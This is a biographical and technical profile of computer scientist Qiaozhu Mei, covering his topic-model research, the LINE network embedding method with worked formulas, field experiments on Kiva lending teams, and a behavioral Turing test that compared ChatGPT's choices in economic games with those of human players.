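# Qiaozhu Mei: from text mining at Illinois to human-AI research at Michigan

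## Doctoral work on text mining at Illinois

Qiaozhu Mei is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, where he is Professor of Information and of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and Associate Dean for Research and Innovation at the School of Information. His research began with text mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections of documents. He later worked on networks and field experiments, and then on comparing AI systems with people. The School of Information's *Qiaozhu Mei* page lists a bachelor's degree from Peking University and a doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

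Mei wrote his dissertation, *Contextual text mining* (Mei, 2010), under ChengXiang Zhai, who also chaired his committee. The other members were Kenneth Church, Jiawei Han and Bruce Schatz. Mei graduated in December 2009, and the university deposited the thesis on January 6, 2010. The thesis is about the information attached to a text, such as its date, its place of writing, its author and the author's social ties. Mei argued that text mining should build in this information from the start, because these things affect what people write about and the words they choose. Most of the papers behind this argument extend one kind of statistical model.

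### How a topic model works

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. A topic about disaster aid, for instance, assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, with high probabilities for words like "relief" and "donate". The researcher chooses the number of topics but doesn't define them. The fitting procedure infers them from which words tend to occur in the same documents, regardless of word order.

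In the version that Mei and Zhai used, it is as if an author wrote each word by chance. With probability λ the word comes from a background distribution, which is simply the word frequencies of the whole collection. Otherwise the author picks one of k topics, in proportions that belong to that particular document, and draws the word from that topic. The probability of word w in document d is then

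p(w | d) = λ p(w | B) + (1 − λ) Σ π(d, j) p(w | θj)

where B is the background, θj is topic j, π(d, j) is the share of topic j in document d, and the sum runs over the k topics.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a news article is 70% about aid and 30% about warning systems, that λ is 0.9, and that "relief" has probability 0.001 in the background, 0.02 in the aid topic and 0.001 in the warning topic. The background contributes 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the topics contribute 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001) = 0.00143. The total is 0.00233, of which the aid topic accounts for 0.0014, or 60%. So if "relief" occurs five times in the article, about three of those occurrences count toward the aid topic. If "the" has probability 0.06 in the background and 0.01 in both topics, the background accounts for 98% of it. The model includes the background to account for common words like this, leaving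 the informative ones to the topics.

In practice nobody knows the topics or proportions, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess. It divides every word in every document as above, re-estimates the topics and proportions from the divided counts, and repeats. It finds only a local maximum, meaning a fit that no small change improves, so Mei and Zhai ran it several times.

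Thomas Hofmann had published the basic model, probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), in 1999, and Zhai and two colleagues had described the version with a background in 2004. Mei and Zhai added context to these models.

### Themes that change over time

Mei first studied how topics, which these papers call "themes", change over time. In *Discovering Evolutionary Theme Patterns from Text* (2005), he and Zhai searched streams of dated documents for the themes in each period, the links between earlier and later themes, and the rise and fall of each theme.

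They cut the stream into periods and fitted the mixture model to each one separately. Then they compared every theme with the themes of later periods, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(θ2 ‖ θ1) = Σ p(w | θ2) log ( p(w | θ2) / p(w | θ1) )

Here θ1 is the earlier theme, θ2 the later one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The direction matters. A word that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 0.023 to the distance (with natural logarithms), while a word that falls from 0.01 to 0.001 takes off only about 0.0023. New vocabulary therefore pushes two themes apart far more than lost vocabulary changes anything. Where the distance is under a chosen threshold, the method draws an arrow from the earlier theme to the later, and a chain of arrows makes a thread. (The formal rule in the paper has the inequality the other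 way round, but the authors' own discussion of the threshold treats a smaller distance as a stronger link.)

To track how themes rose and fell, they fitted one set of themes to the whole collection and joined the documents by date into one long sequence of words. They then tagged each word with a theme or as background, using a hidden Markov model, which describes a system moving between states that are not directly observed. The system could move from one theme to another only through the background state. They measured each theme's strength over time by counting the words tagged with it in a sliding window of days.

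The main test used 7,468 news articles from ten sources about the Asian tsunami of December 2004. Mei and Zhai divided about 50 days into five overlapping periods, with six themes in each and λ at 0.95. One thread ran from music events and British aid to benefit concerts in Hong Kong and then Japan, and another followed survivors' personal stories. In CNN's coverage, all five main themes grew for about ten days after December 24. Coverage of survivors' experiences and of research on the tsunami rose again around January 7, and by January 22 all the themes were at a low level. The second collection was 496 abstracts from 1999 to 2004 from KDD, a leading data mining conference. Work on genes and other biological data grew from almost nothing to one of the strongest themes, while marketing and customer analysis declined throughout.

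These patterns are plausible, but Mei and Zhai tested them only by reading the word lists and judging whether the threads made sense. An arrow shows that two themes share vocabulary, but Mei and Zhai sometimes interpret it as "influence," which is a stronger claim. They ran into this difficulty with the concert thread. Three themes from the first period were all close to the same theme about British donations, and the researchers kept only one of the three because the others did not seem to belong.

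### From time to any context

A year later Mei, Liu and colleagues added location to the analysis of themes over time in *A Probabilistic Approach to Spatiotemporal Theme Pattern Mining on Weblogs*. In the same year, Mei and Zhai's *A Mixture Model for Contextual Text Mining* offered a general model that avoids the need to build a new one for each kind of context. Any recorded fact about a document can serve as context in this model, alone or in combination with others, and contexts can overlap.

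The general model uses "views" and "coverages" for this. A view is a version of all the topics that belongs to one context, so the same topic can have different words in 1995 and in 2005. A coverage is a set of topic proportions, which can also belong to a context, so bloggers in one state can write more about donations than bloggers in another. To produce a word, the model selects a view and a coverage available to the document, then a topic from the coverage, then a word from that view's version of the topic.

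In 9,377 blog posts about Hurricane Katrina, Mei and Zhai treated each of 300 pairings of a US state and a week as a context. They also compared the wording of the aid topic between groups of states. Its leading words included "medical", "health" and "hospital" in the states that the hurricane hit, while in nearby states they were "donate", "relief" and "red" (as in Red Cross). A third test used 1,472 abstracts from 28 years of SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval (the study of search). The topic on retrieval models featured "probabilist", "logic" and "boolean" before 1998, when SIGIR published its first paper on language models for retrieval. From 1998 on, the topic's leading words were "model", "language" and "estimate".

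The full model has so many free parameters that EM can converge to a poor solution, so in their experiments Mei and Zhai used restricted versions that held either the coverage or the views fixed across contexts. For the versions with several views, they also started EM from the view that covers all documents. They noted that there was no agreed way to score such results and left that problem for future work.

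### Opinions and labels

Two papers from 2007 dealt with other gaps, one of which was opinion. A burst of blog posts about a product may be praise or complaint, and an ordinary topic model mixes the two. *Topic Sentiment Mixture*, by Mei, Ling and colleagues, added a step to the process in which each word, once it has a topic, is also neutral, positive or negative. Neutral words come from the topic's own distribution, while positive and negative words come from two sentiment distributions that all topics share.

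EM by itself does not separate opinion words from topic words, because they occur together. Mei and his coauthors therefore learned the sentiment distributions first, from posts on ten subjects that a blog search engine called Opinmind had already sorted into positive and negative. The range of subjects mattered because learning from posts about films alone put "harry" and "brokeback" among the positive words, and learning from posts about cities alone put "traffic" among the negative ones.

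Mei and colleagues tested the model on 2,988 blog posts about the iPod and 1,000 about *The Da Vinci Code*. Positive comments on the iPod Nano rose sharply around its launch in early September 2005. Negative comments rose several weeks later, and their share increased suddenly in October, at the time of complaints and a lawsuit over scratches. The model made obvious mistakes, such as classifying "anybody is interested in it?" as positive, which they attributed to treating words one at a time. In *Hidden Topic Sentiment Model* (2016), Rahman and Wang objected that a simple mixture of this kind misses the finer dependence between aspects and opinions. Their model assigns all the words in a sentence to the same topic.

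The other gap was that topics have no names. Mei, Shen and Zhai (2007), in *Automatic Labeling of Multinomial Topic Models*, set out to find a short phrase for each. Picking a phrase made of the topic's most probable words is risky: a computer science topic with "tree" and "apple" in it may have nothing to do with apple trees. So they scored a candidate phrase l by the company it keeps:

Score(l, θ) = Σ p(w | θ) log ( p(w, l) / ( p(w) p(l) ) )

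The logarithm is positive when word w and phrase l occur together more often than they would by chance. A good label tends to occur with many of the topic's important words. Further adjustments lower the scores of phrases that fit other topics equally well or repeat a label already chosen.

Three assessors ranked the output of three methods on 1,848 abstracts from the database conference SIGMOD and 2,246 Associated Press articles, with two points for first place and none for last. With one label per topic, the new method averaged 1.49 on the abstracts, against 0.76 for showing the topic's top word. On the news articles the two were almost level, at 1.02 and 0.97, but the gap was wider with five labels. Human-written labels did better than the automatic ones, which included "air force" for a topic about a plane crash. In a direct comparison of single labels, the human-written ones scored 0.65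 to 0.35 on the abstracts and 0.76 to 0.24 on the news.

### Topics on a network

Social ties are harder to use as context than dates, because they connect documents to one another. Mei's first major paper on networks dates from 2008, and he returned to the subject at Michigan with LINE, a 2015 network embedding method. The 2008 paper, *Topic Modeling with Network Regularization*, written with Cai and colleagues, starts from the observation that researchers who often write together probably work on the same topics. A method that uses only text can separate a professor from a student whose wording differs, while one that uses only links can put a biologist and a computer scientist in the same community because they once shared a paper.

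Their answer was to fit the topics to the text while charging a penalty whenever linked documents have different topic proportions. In the simplest case, with one document at each node of the network, the procedure looks for the topics and proportions that make this quantity as small as possible:

O = −(1 − λ) Σ c(w, d) log Σ p(θj | d) p(w | θj) + (λ / 2) Σ w(u, v) Σ ( p(θj | u) − p(θj | v) )²

The first part measures how badly the topics fit the text. Its outer sum runs over all documents and words, and c(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d. The second part sums over all links, where w(u, v) is the strength of the link between u and v, and the quantity being squared is the difference between their shares of topic j. The λ here is a different quantity from the background weight above. When it is 0, the method is plain PLSA, and when it is 1, the text has no effect.

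Suppose two authors have written three papers together, and their proportions over two topics are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared differences sum to 0.32, so the penalty is ½ × 3 × 0.32 = 0.48 before it is multiplied by the weight λ.

An exact solution would require solving a very large system of equations repeatedly, so Mei and colleagues took a shortcut. Each round runs the ordinary EM update, then moves every document's proportions part of the way toward the average of its neighbors'. If the two authors have no other links and each moves 30% of the way, the first goes from 0.9 to 0.78 on topic one and the second from 0.5 to 0.62. The penalty drops from 0.48 to about 0.08. The averaging repeats until the overall objective starts to get worse.

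For the main experiment, they collected the titles of papers from four conferences, SIGIR, KDD, NIPS (machine learning) and WWW (the web), and linked authors who had written together. The resulting network had 9,041 authors and 16,902 links. Plain PLSA with four topics produced mixed topics, such as one with "term", "question" and "protein" among its top words. With the network penalty, the four topics closely matched the four conferences. They then assigned each researcher to a topic and compared the resulting communities with those from Normalized Cut, a standard algorithm that uses only the links.

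| Method | Weight of links between communities | Normalized cut (lower is better) | Authors in each community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLSA (text only) | 4,831 | 1.25 | 2,280; 2,178; 2,326; 2,257 |
| Network-regularized PLSA | 662 | 0.13 | 2,636; 1,989; 3,069; 1,347 |
| Normalized Cut (links only) | 855 | 0.12 | 2,699; 6,323; 8; 11 |

The fall from 4,831 to 662 is weaker evidence than the last row, because the penalty directly discourages those links. An algorithm that uses only links separates the network about as well, but two of its four communities have just 8 and 11 members, too few to represent a research field. Using the text prevents this by connecting researchers who share a subject but no co-authors.

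A second experiment linked neighboring US states. In 4,341 blog posts about Katrina, plain PLSA gave a topic about the storms more weight in Maine, Michigan and Rhode Island than in Louisiana or Mississippi, which the authors attributed to sparse data. With the penalty, the topic was densest along the Gulf of Mexico and thinned out to the north and west, which is closer to what happened. But the method assumes that neighbors are alike, so the map is smooth partly because of that assumption, and a real difference between two adjacent states would shrink along with the noise.

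A University of Illinois course slide, *Network Supervised Topic Modeling*, presents the idea as a method that works with any generative model and any network.

### Student honors

Mei was twice runner-up for the best student paper award at KDD. The 2006 paper, written with Dong Xin, Hong Cheng, Jiawei Han and Zhai, was on generating descriptions for frequent patterns, which are combinations of items that recur often in data. The 2007 paper was the one on labeling topics, according to the University of Michigan's *Selected Publications* list. His University of Michigan page also lists a Yahoo! PhD Student Fellowship for 2007–2008, which supported the network paper, and the C. L. and Jane Liu Award from Illinois in 2007.

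In 2010, Mei's dissertation was a finalist for the doctoral dissertation award of SIGKDD, the professional group behind the KDD conference. It did not win, but the committee gave certificates to Mei and another finalist, Pauli Miettinen of the University of Helsinki, according to KDnuggets' *SIGKDD Outstanding Doctoral Dissertations* (2010).

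## Networks, field experiments and program leadership at Michigan

After Illinois, Mei joined the University of Michigan School of Information as an assistant professor, the title listed in his undated VideoLectures biography. By January 2017 he was an associate professor of information and of electrical engineering and computer science, according to the school's *How a team-based approach boosts charitable lending* (2017). The school's report on a 2023 paper lists him as a full professor. During these years his research moved from text to networks and from what people write to what they do, though he kept working on topic models for some time.

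### How much text a topic model needs

Mei's early papers applied topic models to a few hundred abstracts in one case and thousands of blog posts in another, with no theory of how much text was enough. *Understanding the Limiting Factors of Topic Modeling via Posterior Contraction Analysis* (2014), by Jian Tang, Zhaoshi Meng, XuanLong Nguyen, Mei and Ming Zhang, addressed that question for latent Dirichlet allocation, a Bayesian relative of PLSA. A Bayesian model produces a range of possible topics, weighted by how plausible the data make them. "Posterior contraction" is the narrowing of this range around the true topics as data accumulate. The paper proves bounds on how fast the range narrows and reports experiments on simulated and real text. With only a few documents, the model isn't guaranteed to find the topics, however long the documents are. Having a huge number of documents doesn't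 help much if each is very short, such as a single tweet. Fitting many more topics than the text contains also slows the narrowing badly, while topics with clearly different vocabularies are easier to find. According to the University of Michigan publication list, the paper won the best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

### LINE: turning a network into vectors

A network embedding gives each node of a network a short list of numbers, called a vector, so that related nodes get similar vectors. Ordinary software can then classify the nodes, draw them on a map or predict missing links. The classical methods needed computation that grew at least with the square of the number of nodes, which ruled them out for a network like Twitter, which had 175 million active users in 2012. *LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) presented a method whose computation grows only in proportion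 to the number of links. Jian Tang, then at Microsoft Research Asia, was the first author and Mei the last of six.

LINE (Large-scale Information Network Embedding) uses two kinds of closeness. First-order proximity is the strength of the direct link between two nodes, and is zero if they have none. Second-order proximity is the similarity between their sets of neighbors. The second kind matters because the data on most real networks are missing some links. Two people with the same ten friends probably have something in common, even if the data show no link between them.

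In a network of five researchers, A to E, the weight of a link is the number of papers two of them have written together. A and B have each written one paper with C and one with D, while D and E have written four together. D and E therefore have the highest first-order proximity in the network, but no second-order proximity, because they have no neighbor in common. A and B have no first-order proximity because they have never written a paper together, but their second-order proximity is the highest because their neighbors are identical.

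For first-order proximity, LINE models the probability of a link between nodes i and j as

p1(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ui · uj))

where ui and uj are the two vectors and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

O1 = −Σ wij log p1(i, j)

where wij is the weight of the link and the sum runs over all links. If the dot product for D and E is 0, then p1 is 0.5 and the pair adds 4 × 0.69 = 2.77 to the loss. Raising the dot product to 2 makes p1 0.88 and cuts the pair's share to 0.51. The same change for A and C saves much less, from 0.69 to 0.13, because their link has a weight of only 1.

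Second-order proximity requires another vector for each node, u′, which represents the node in its role as somebody else's neighbor. The probability that a link from node i leads to node j is

p2(j | i) = exp(u′j · ui) / Σ exp(u′k · ui)

with the sum running over every node k in the network, and the loss is

O2 = −Σ wij log p2(j | i)

Here each undirected link counts as two, one in each direction. Half of A's link weight goes to C and half to D, so training moves p2 toward 0.5 for each of them. Suppose A's vector has a dot product of 2 with the neighbor vectors of C and D, and of 0 with the other three. Then p2 is 0.42 for both C and D, and training will raise both values. B has the same targets as A, so their vectors end up close together. Both losses come from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Mei used to compare themes in 2005.

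### Making the training fast and stable

The sum in p2 runs over every node, which is hopelessly slow if there are two million of them and the calculation has to happen at every step. LINE avoids this with negative sampling, a technique from word embedding. For each real link from i to j, the method draws K nodes at random and maximizes

log σ(u′j · ui) + Σ log σ(−u′n · ui)

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and n runs over the random nodes. In other words, training raises the score of the real neighbor and lowers the scores of the random ones. Tang and colleagues used five random nodes per link. They drew well-connected nodes more often, in proportion to total link weight raised to the power 3/4, which holds back the biggest nodes a little. D has 37.5% of the total weight in the example, and the method would draw it about 33% of the time. First-order training needs random nodes too, because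 otherwise it could get a perfect score by making every vector infinitely large.

The other difficulty came from the links' weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the vectors one link at a time. Because the loss multiplies each link's term by its weight, the size of each adjustment is also multiplied by the weight. In a network of words that occur near each other, some pairs occur together a handful of times and others tens of thousands of times. A step size large enough for the rare pairs makes the vectors overshoot on the common ones, while a step size small enough for the common pairs means the rare ones barely move the vectors.

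LINE instead picks links with probability proportional to their weight and treats each picked link as having a weight of 1. In the example, the weights add up to 8, so half of all steps go to D–E and an eighth to each of the other four links. D–E still has four times the influence of A–C, but through four times as many steps rather than larger ones. A precomputed lookup structure called an alias table keeps each draw equally fast however many links there are.

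LINE trains the two sets of vectors separately. For tasks with labeled examples, the simplest way to use both is to join them end to end, so two vectors of 128 numbers become one of 256. First-order proximity works only in undirected networks, so LINE can use only second-order proximity for citation networks, where links go one way.

### LINE against DeepWalk

The main competing method was DeepWalk, published a year earlier. It takes random walks through the network and runs a word embedding method on them, treating each walk as a sentence. Tang and colleagues compared the two on five networks. The scores below are micro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100. The classifier trained on half of the labeled items, except on YouTube, where it used 10% of the nodes.

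| Network | Nodes | Links | LINE | DeepWalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in Wikipedia | 1,985,098 | 1,000,924,086 | 83.16 | 80.92 |
| Flickr users | 1,715,256 | 22,613,981 | 64.53 | 61.69 |
| YouTube users | 1,138,499 | 2,990,443 | 46.08 | 45.81 |
| Citations between authors | 524,061 | 20,580,238 | 63.84 | 64.92 |
| Citations between papers | 781,109 | 4,191,677 | 60.94 | 55.07 |

(The Flickr and YouTube figures for DeepWalk are for vectors of 256 numbers, to match LINE's joined ones.)

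On the Wikipedia network, second-order LINE took 2.55 hours on a single machine with 40 processor cores and a terabyte of memory, while DeepWalk took 16.64 hours. The researchers also tested word analogies, such as finding "Paris" from "France" given the pair "China" and "Beijing". LINE got 66.1% right and DeepWalk 43.7%. But DeepWalk cannot use link weights, so it treated words that occur together once the same as words that occur together thousands of times. The gap reflects the use of weights more than second-order proximity. Comparing LINE with a version without edge sampling is a better test of its design. That version scored only 14.5% on the same analogies.

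DeepWalk did better where nodes had few links. On YouTube, where nodes averaged about five links, it beat second-order LINE used alone, and it slightly beat the joined version when the classifier was trained on only 1% of the nodes. It also beat LINE on the network of citations between authors. Tang and colleagues then added neighbors of neighbors to the poorly connected nodes in that network, which raised LINE's score from 63.84 to 66.19, above DeepWalk's.

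### LINE as matrix factorization, and after

Two years later, Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, worked out what these methods were computing. If the vectors are long enough, and the method draws random nodes in simple proportion to their link weight, then second-order LINE reaches its best solution when

ui · u′j = log ( V wij / (b di dj) )

Here di is the total weight of node i's links, V is the sum of these totals over all nodes, and b is the number of random nodes per link. LINE therefore approximates a large table, with one such value for each pair of nodes, as the product of two much smaller tables. In the five-node example, V is 16. With b set to 1, the value for A and C is log(16 × 1 / (2 × 2)) = 1.39, and the value for D and E is log(16 × 4 / (6 × 4)) = 0.98. The link between A and C has less weight but a higher value because A and C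 have few other links, which makes theirs more surprising. Apart from b, this is the comparison with chance that Mei used in 2007 to choose labels for topics.

Qiu and colleagues also showed that second-order LINE is a special case of DeepWalk that uses only nodes one step apart on the walk. That helps explain the YouTube result, since a node with five links has little information within one step, and DeepWalk used nodes up to ten steps away. Their method, NetMF, builds DeepWalk's table explicitly and factorizes it. On four networks, it improved on DeepWalk and LINE by up to 50%.

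LINE also needed careful tuning for some uses. *Community detection in networks using graph embeddings* (2020) reports tests on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes with known communities. With the best settings, first-order LINE slightly outperformed two standard community detection algorithms, Infomap and Louvain. The second-order and joined versions did far worse, and the default settings gave very poor results. The same researchers found LINE too slow to tune on networks of 10,000 nodes, although the method is known for its speed.

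Graph neural networks, which spread from about 2017, then replaced LINE for much of the work it had been designed for. LINE stores a separate vector for each node and learns it from the links alone. A graph neural network learns a rule that computes a node's vector from its own attributes, such as the text of a paper, and from the vectors of its neighbors. The rule can be trained directly for a specific task and applied to nodes that were not in the training data. LINE needs more training to add a new node, and can't add one that has no links. Tang and colleagues had left that case for future work, suggesting that text might help. In 2021 the survey *Network Representation Learning* listed LINE as a method outside deep learning and noted that it doesn't preserve relations beyond two steps. LINE remains a common baseline and a reasonable choice for a large network whose nodes have no attributes.

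In July 2026 the ACM Web Conference Steering Committee (2026) gave LINE its Seoul Test of Time Award, noting that it had been cited more than 7,100 times. The award committee's chair credited it with handling graphs of a billion nodes, although the largest network in the paper had two million nodes and a billion links. Mei told Hindi (2026), in *Qiaozhu Mei earns 2026 Seoul Test of Time Award*, that large language models also turn their data into points in a continuous space, and that LINE was among the early works on what he called "a basic representation strategy for modern AI." This claim is fair for networks, but the strategy had already been used for words, and LINE took its negative sampling from that work.

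### Lending teams on Kiva

Mei was also working with economists by 2012, more than a decade before his studies of chatbots. That year he published a paper with Yan Chen, an economist at the School of Information, and others on why people lend money on Kiva, a website where anyone can make interest-free loans of $25 or more to small businesses, mostly in developing countries. Lenders can join teams, and a leaderboard ranks the teams by how much they have lent. A second study, *Does Team Competition Increase Pro-Social Lending* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found that lenders who join teams make 1.2 more loans a month. On its own, this difference could simply mean that keen lenders join teams.

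*Recommending teams promotes prosocial lending in online microfinance* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The researchers selected 69,802 active lenders who had never joined a team and randomly assigned them to eight groups. One group got no email, and another got an email saying only that teams exist. The other six got an email recommending three teams, chosen by the members' location, the similarity of their loans, or the teams' leaderboard rank. For each method, one group was given a reason for the recommendation and the other was not. Kiva sent 61,077 emails in one day in 2014, and the researchers tracked the lenders for two months.

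After the researchers dropped emails that bounced and accounts that had gone private, 64,800 lenders remained, of whom 20,371 had opened the email. Few joined a team, about 0.45% of lenders who weren't sent an email and 0.98% of those who were. The most effective email recommended nearby teams and explained why, and 3% of those who opened it joined a team. Location-based recommendations also had the most influence on which team people chose. Of the joiners who received them, 68% picked a recommended team, compared with 42% for recommendations based on loan history and 44% for those based on the leaderboard.

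The main result is that joining a team raised lending by $392 in the following week. Simply comparing joiners with everyone else would bring back the problem of keen lenders, so the researchers used the random email as an "instrument". They took the difference in lending between people who got an email and people who didn't, and attributed all of it to the extra people who joined. Working backward from the researchers' figures, the emails raised lending by about $2 per recipient. Dividing that by the extra 0.53% who joined gives roughly $392.

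The calculation assumes that the email affected lending only by getting people to join. If it also reminded a few people to lend without joining, the estimate for joiners would be much too high. Ai and colleagues respond that merely contacting Kiva lenders had not changed their lending in an earlier experiment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $100 to $680, and it applies only to people who would join because of an email. Over 30 days, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Ai and colleagues suggest that this is because lenders wait for their loans to be repaid before lending again, but some may just have made planned loans sooner.

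They describe $392 as more than 15 times the median Kiva lender's lifetime contribution of $25. That comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the median participant in the experiment had already made 22 loans, worth at least $550, while more than a third of Kiva's members had never made one.

Mei and Yan Chen next studied teams in paid work. In 2018 they registered *Inter-team status competition for ride sharing*, an experiment with drivers for DiDi, the Chinese ride-sharing company. In a related experiment, *Putting Teams into the Gig Economy* (2023), Ai, Chen and colleagues put drivers into teams that competed for cash prizes. These drivers worked longer hours and earned 12% more revenue than drivers without teams. *Virtual teams in a gig economy*, by Ye, Ai and colleagues, then compared the effects, among 27,790 drivers, of showing them their team's rank, their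 own rank within the team, or only their own performance. Mei had been running experiments on human cooperation for years when he later gave chatbots the games that economists use to measure trust and generosity.

### Honors and leadership

The National Science Foundation gave Mei its CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers, in 2011. Two more best paper awards followed the one at ICML. *Beyond Ranking*, on arranging a whole page of search results instead of only putting them in order, won at the web search conference WSDM in 2016. *Emoji-Powered Representation Learning for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification* won at WWW 2019. English has far more text labeled as positive or negative than most languages do, so Mei and his co-authors used emojis, which people use in every language, to help transfer what a model learns from English to Japanese, French and German. The Association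 for Computing Machinery (ACM) made Mei a Distinguished Member in 2017, and he co-chaired its SIGIR conference in 2018, according to his University of Michigan page.

He was also the founding director of the Master of Applied Data Science, the School of Information's first online degree. It received final approval in October 2018 (University of Michigan School of Information, *New online graduate degree receives final approval*, 2018). The degree runs on Coursera, and the first 147 students started in September 2019. The school designed it for people with jobs, dividing it into four-week, one-credit modules. Students could take one to three modules a month and finish in one to three years. Projects are a large part of the courses. At least 61 of the first students applied to graduate in August 2021 (University of Michigan School of Information, *UMSI's online MADS degree graduating its first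 students*, 2021).

Kevyn Collins-Thompson took over as director on June 1, 2022. The program had 498 students in fall 2025, more than a quarter of the 1,821 students at the University of Michigan School of Information, according to the school's *Fast Facts*. The school's employment reports list 319 graduates of the program for 2024 and 150 for 2025. By summer 2024, Mei had become the school's associate dean for research and innovation.

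## Testing chatbots with economic games

Mei's first studies of generative AI appeared in 2023. One analyzed logs of the prompts people type into text-to-image systems. In another, he and researchers at Google trained a language model to write for a particular user by drawing on that person's earlier documents. He then studied the choices chatbots make, using methods from economics as he had in his field experiments.

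*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's choices with those of tens of thousands of people. Mei wrote it with Yutong Xie of Michigan, Walter Yuan of the company MobLab, and Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2024, following a preprint, *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), that had a long supplement on their methods. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a machine passes if a person talking to it can't tell it from a human, but Mei and his co-authors used decisions instead of conversation.

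### The games and the players

An economic game is a controlled task with set rules and payoffs. The team chose six well-known ones.

| Game | Rules | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator | One player divides $100 with another, who has to accept. | Altruism |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split of $100. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. | Fairness, spite |
| Trust | An investor with $100 passes any part of it to a banker. That part triples, and the banker decides how much to return. | Trust, fairness, altruism, reciprocity |
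| Bomb risk | A player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each. One box hides a bomb that wipes out the earnings. | Attitude to risk |
| Public goods | Four players with $20 each put any part of it into a common pot. Every player then receives half of the total in the pot. | Cooperation, altruism, free-riding |
| Prisoner's dilemma | In each of five rounds, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. | Cooperation, reciprocity, strategy |

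In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing.

The main subjects were two models from March 2023, both long obsolete. The paper calls them ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3, though the second was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each model played every role at least 30 times, in separate sessions. The money was imaginary, so the chatbots' choices were hypothetical.

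The chatbots also took a standard survey of the "Big Five" personality traits, rating 50 statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 scored higher than 53% of people on extraversion, 63% on conscientiousness, 41% on neuroticism, 38% on openness and 32% on agreeableness. ChatGPT-3 scored lower on agreeableness and openness, above only 17% and 5% of people. The low agreeableness is surprising because both chatbots were generous in the games. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, Jackson contrasted ChatGPT, which helps but without much of a smile, with an official who politely refuses to help.

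The human data covered 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 19,719 had taken the personality test online. The other 88,595, mostly college and high school students, had played the games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for running economics experiments in classrooms. Mei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that students are not representative of humanity as a whole.

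Mei is an unpaid scientific advisor to MobLab and has an ownership stake in it, according to a disclosure in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. Jackson is the company's chief scientific advisor on the same terms, and Yuan is its chief executive. The January 2024 version of the Turing test preprint names MobLab as Yuan's employer and as the source of the data. It has no statement of competing interests, which journals usually collect at publication. If the advisors already held their stakes then, at least two of the four authors stood to gain from showing that MobLab's data are useful, though it is less clear that they stood to gain from ChatGPT passing.

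### How the behavioral Turing test is scored

A program, rather than a human judge, scores the behavioral Turing test. For each role in each game, it draws one choice at random from the chatbot's sessions and one from the human records, then looks up how common each choice is among people. The more common choice counts as more human, and equally common choices, which are usually identical, count as a tie. A chatbot passes if it does at least as well as humans do when matched against other humans over 10,000 draws.

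Suppose that in the dictator game half of all people split the money evenly, 30% give nothing and 20% give $25. A machine that always splits evenly never loses, because it ties with the half who do the same and beats everyone else, whose choices are less common. Two randomly chosen people tie 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and each wins 31% of the time. A machine that reproduced the human mix exactly would get the same score as humans, which is lower than that of the machine that always splits evenly. A person who gives $25 would lose 80% of the time.

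The test therefore measures how typical a choice is, and a machine can pass it by making the same choice every time. Mei and colleagues make much the same point in a footnote. A judge who knew the machine's habits would treat an even split as a sign of the machine, and would identify the machine whenever the two choices differed. They decided against using such a judge because Turing's judge doesn't have that knowledge.

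Mei and his co-authors do not treat the chatbots' narrow range of choices as a failure. The human data mostly contain one choice per person, so they show how people differ from one another, while all of a chatbot's choices come from a single player. A person who answered the same question 30 times might not vary much either. But Mei and his co-authors accept that the narrow range matters when one chatbot deals with a huge number of people. They count the chatbot's predictability as an advantage, but its narrow range could also reduce diversity in how people and institutions make important decisions.

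### Results game by game

The scores for ChatGPT-4 show how often its choice was more typical than a random person's, equally typical or less typical.

| Role | More typical (%) | Tie (%) | Less typical (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator | 45.6 | 20.6 | 33.9 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 66.1 | 33.9 | 0 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 38.8 | 18.6 | 42.6 |
| Trust, investor | 24.8 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| Trust, banker | 53.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
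| Public goods | 63.4 | 20.6 | 15.9 |
| Bomb risk | 66.0 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| Average for a human | 39.5 | 21.1 | 39.5 |

ChatGPT-4 passed overall. ChatGPT-3 failed, with 30.0% wins and 45.3% losses, and it won more often than a human in only two of the eight roles.

As proposer in the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 offered $50 every time. That is also the most common human offer, but only a third of people make it, so when compared with human players ChatGPT-4 tied with that third and beat everyone else. It also gave $50 every time as dictator, while people gave about $26 on average and ChatGPT-3 most often gave $30.

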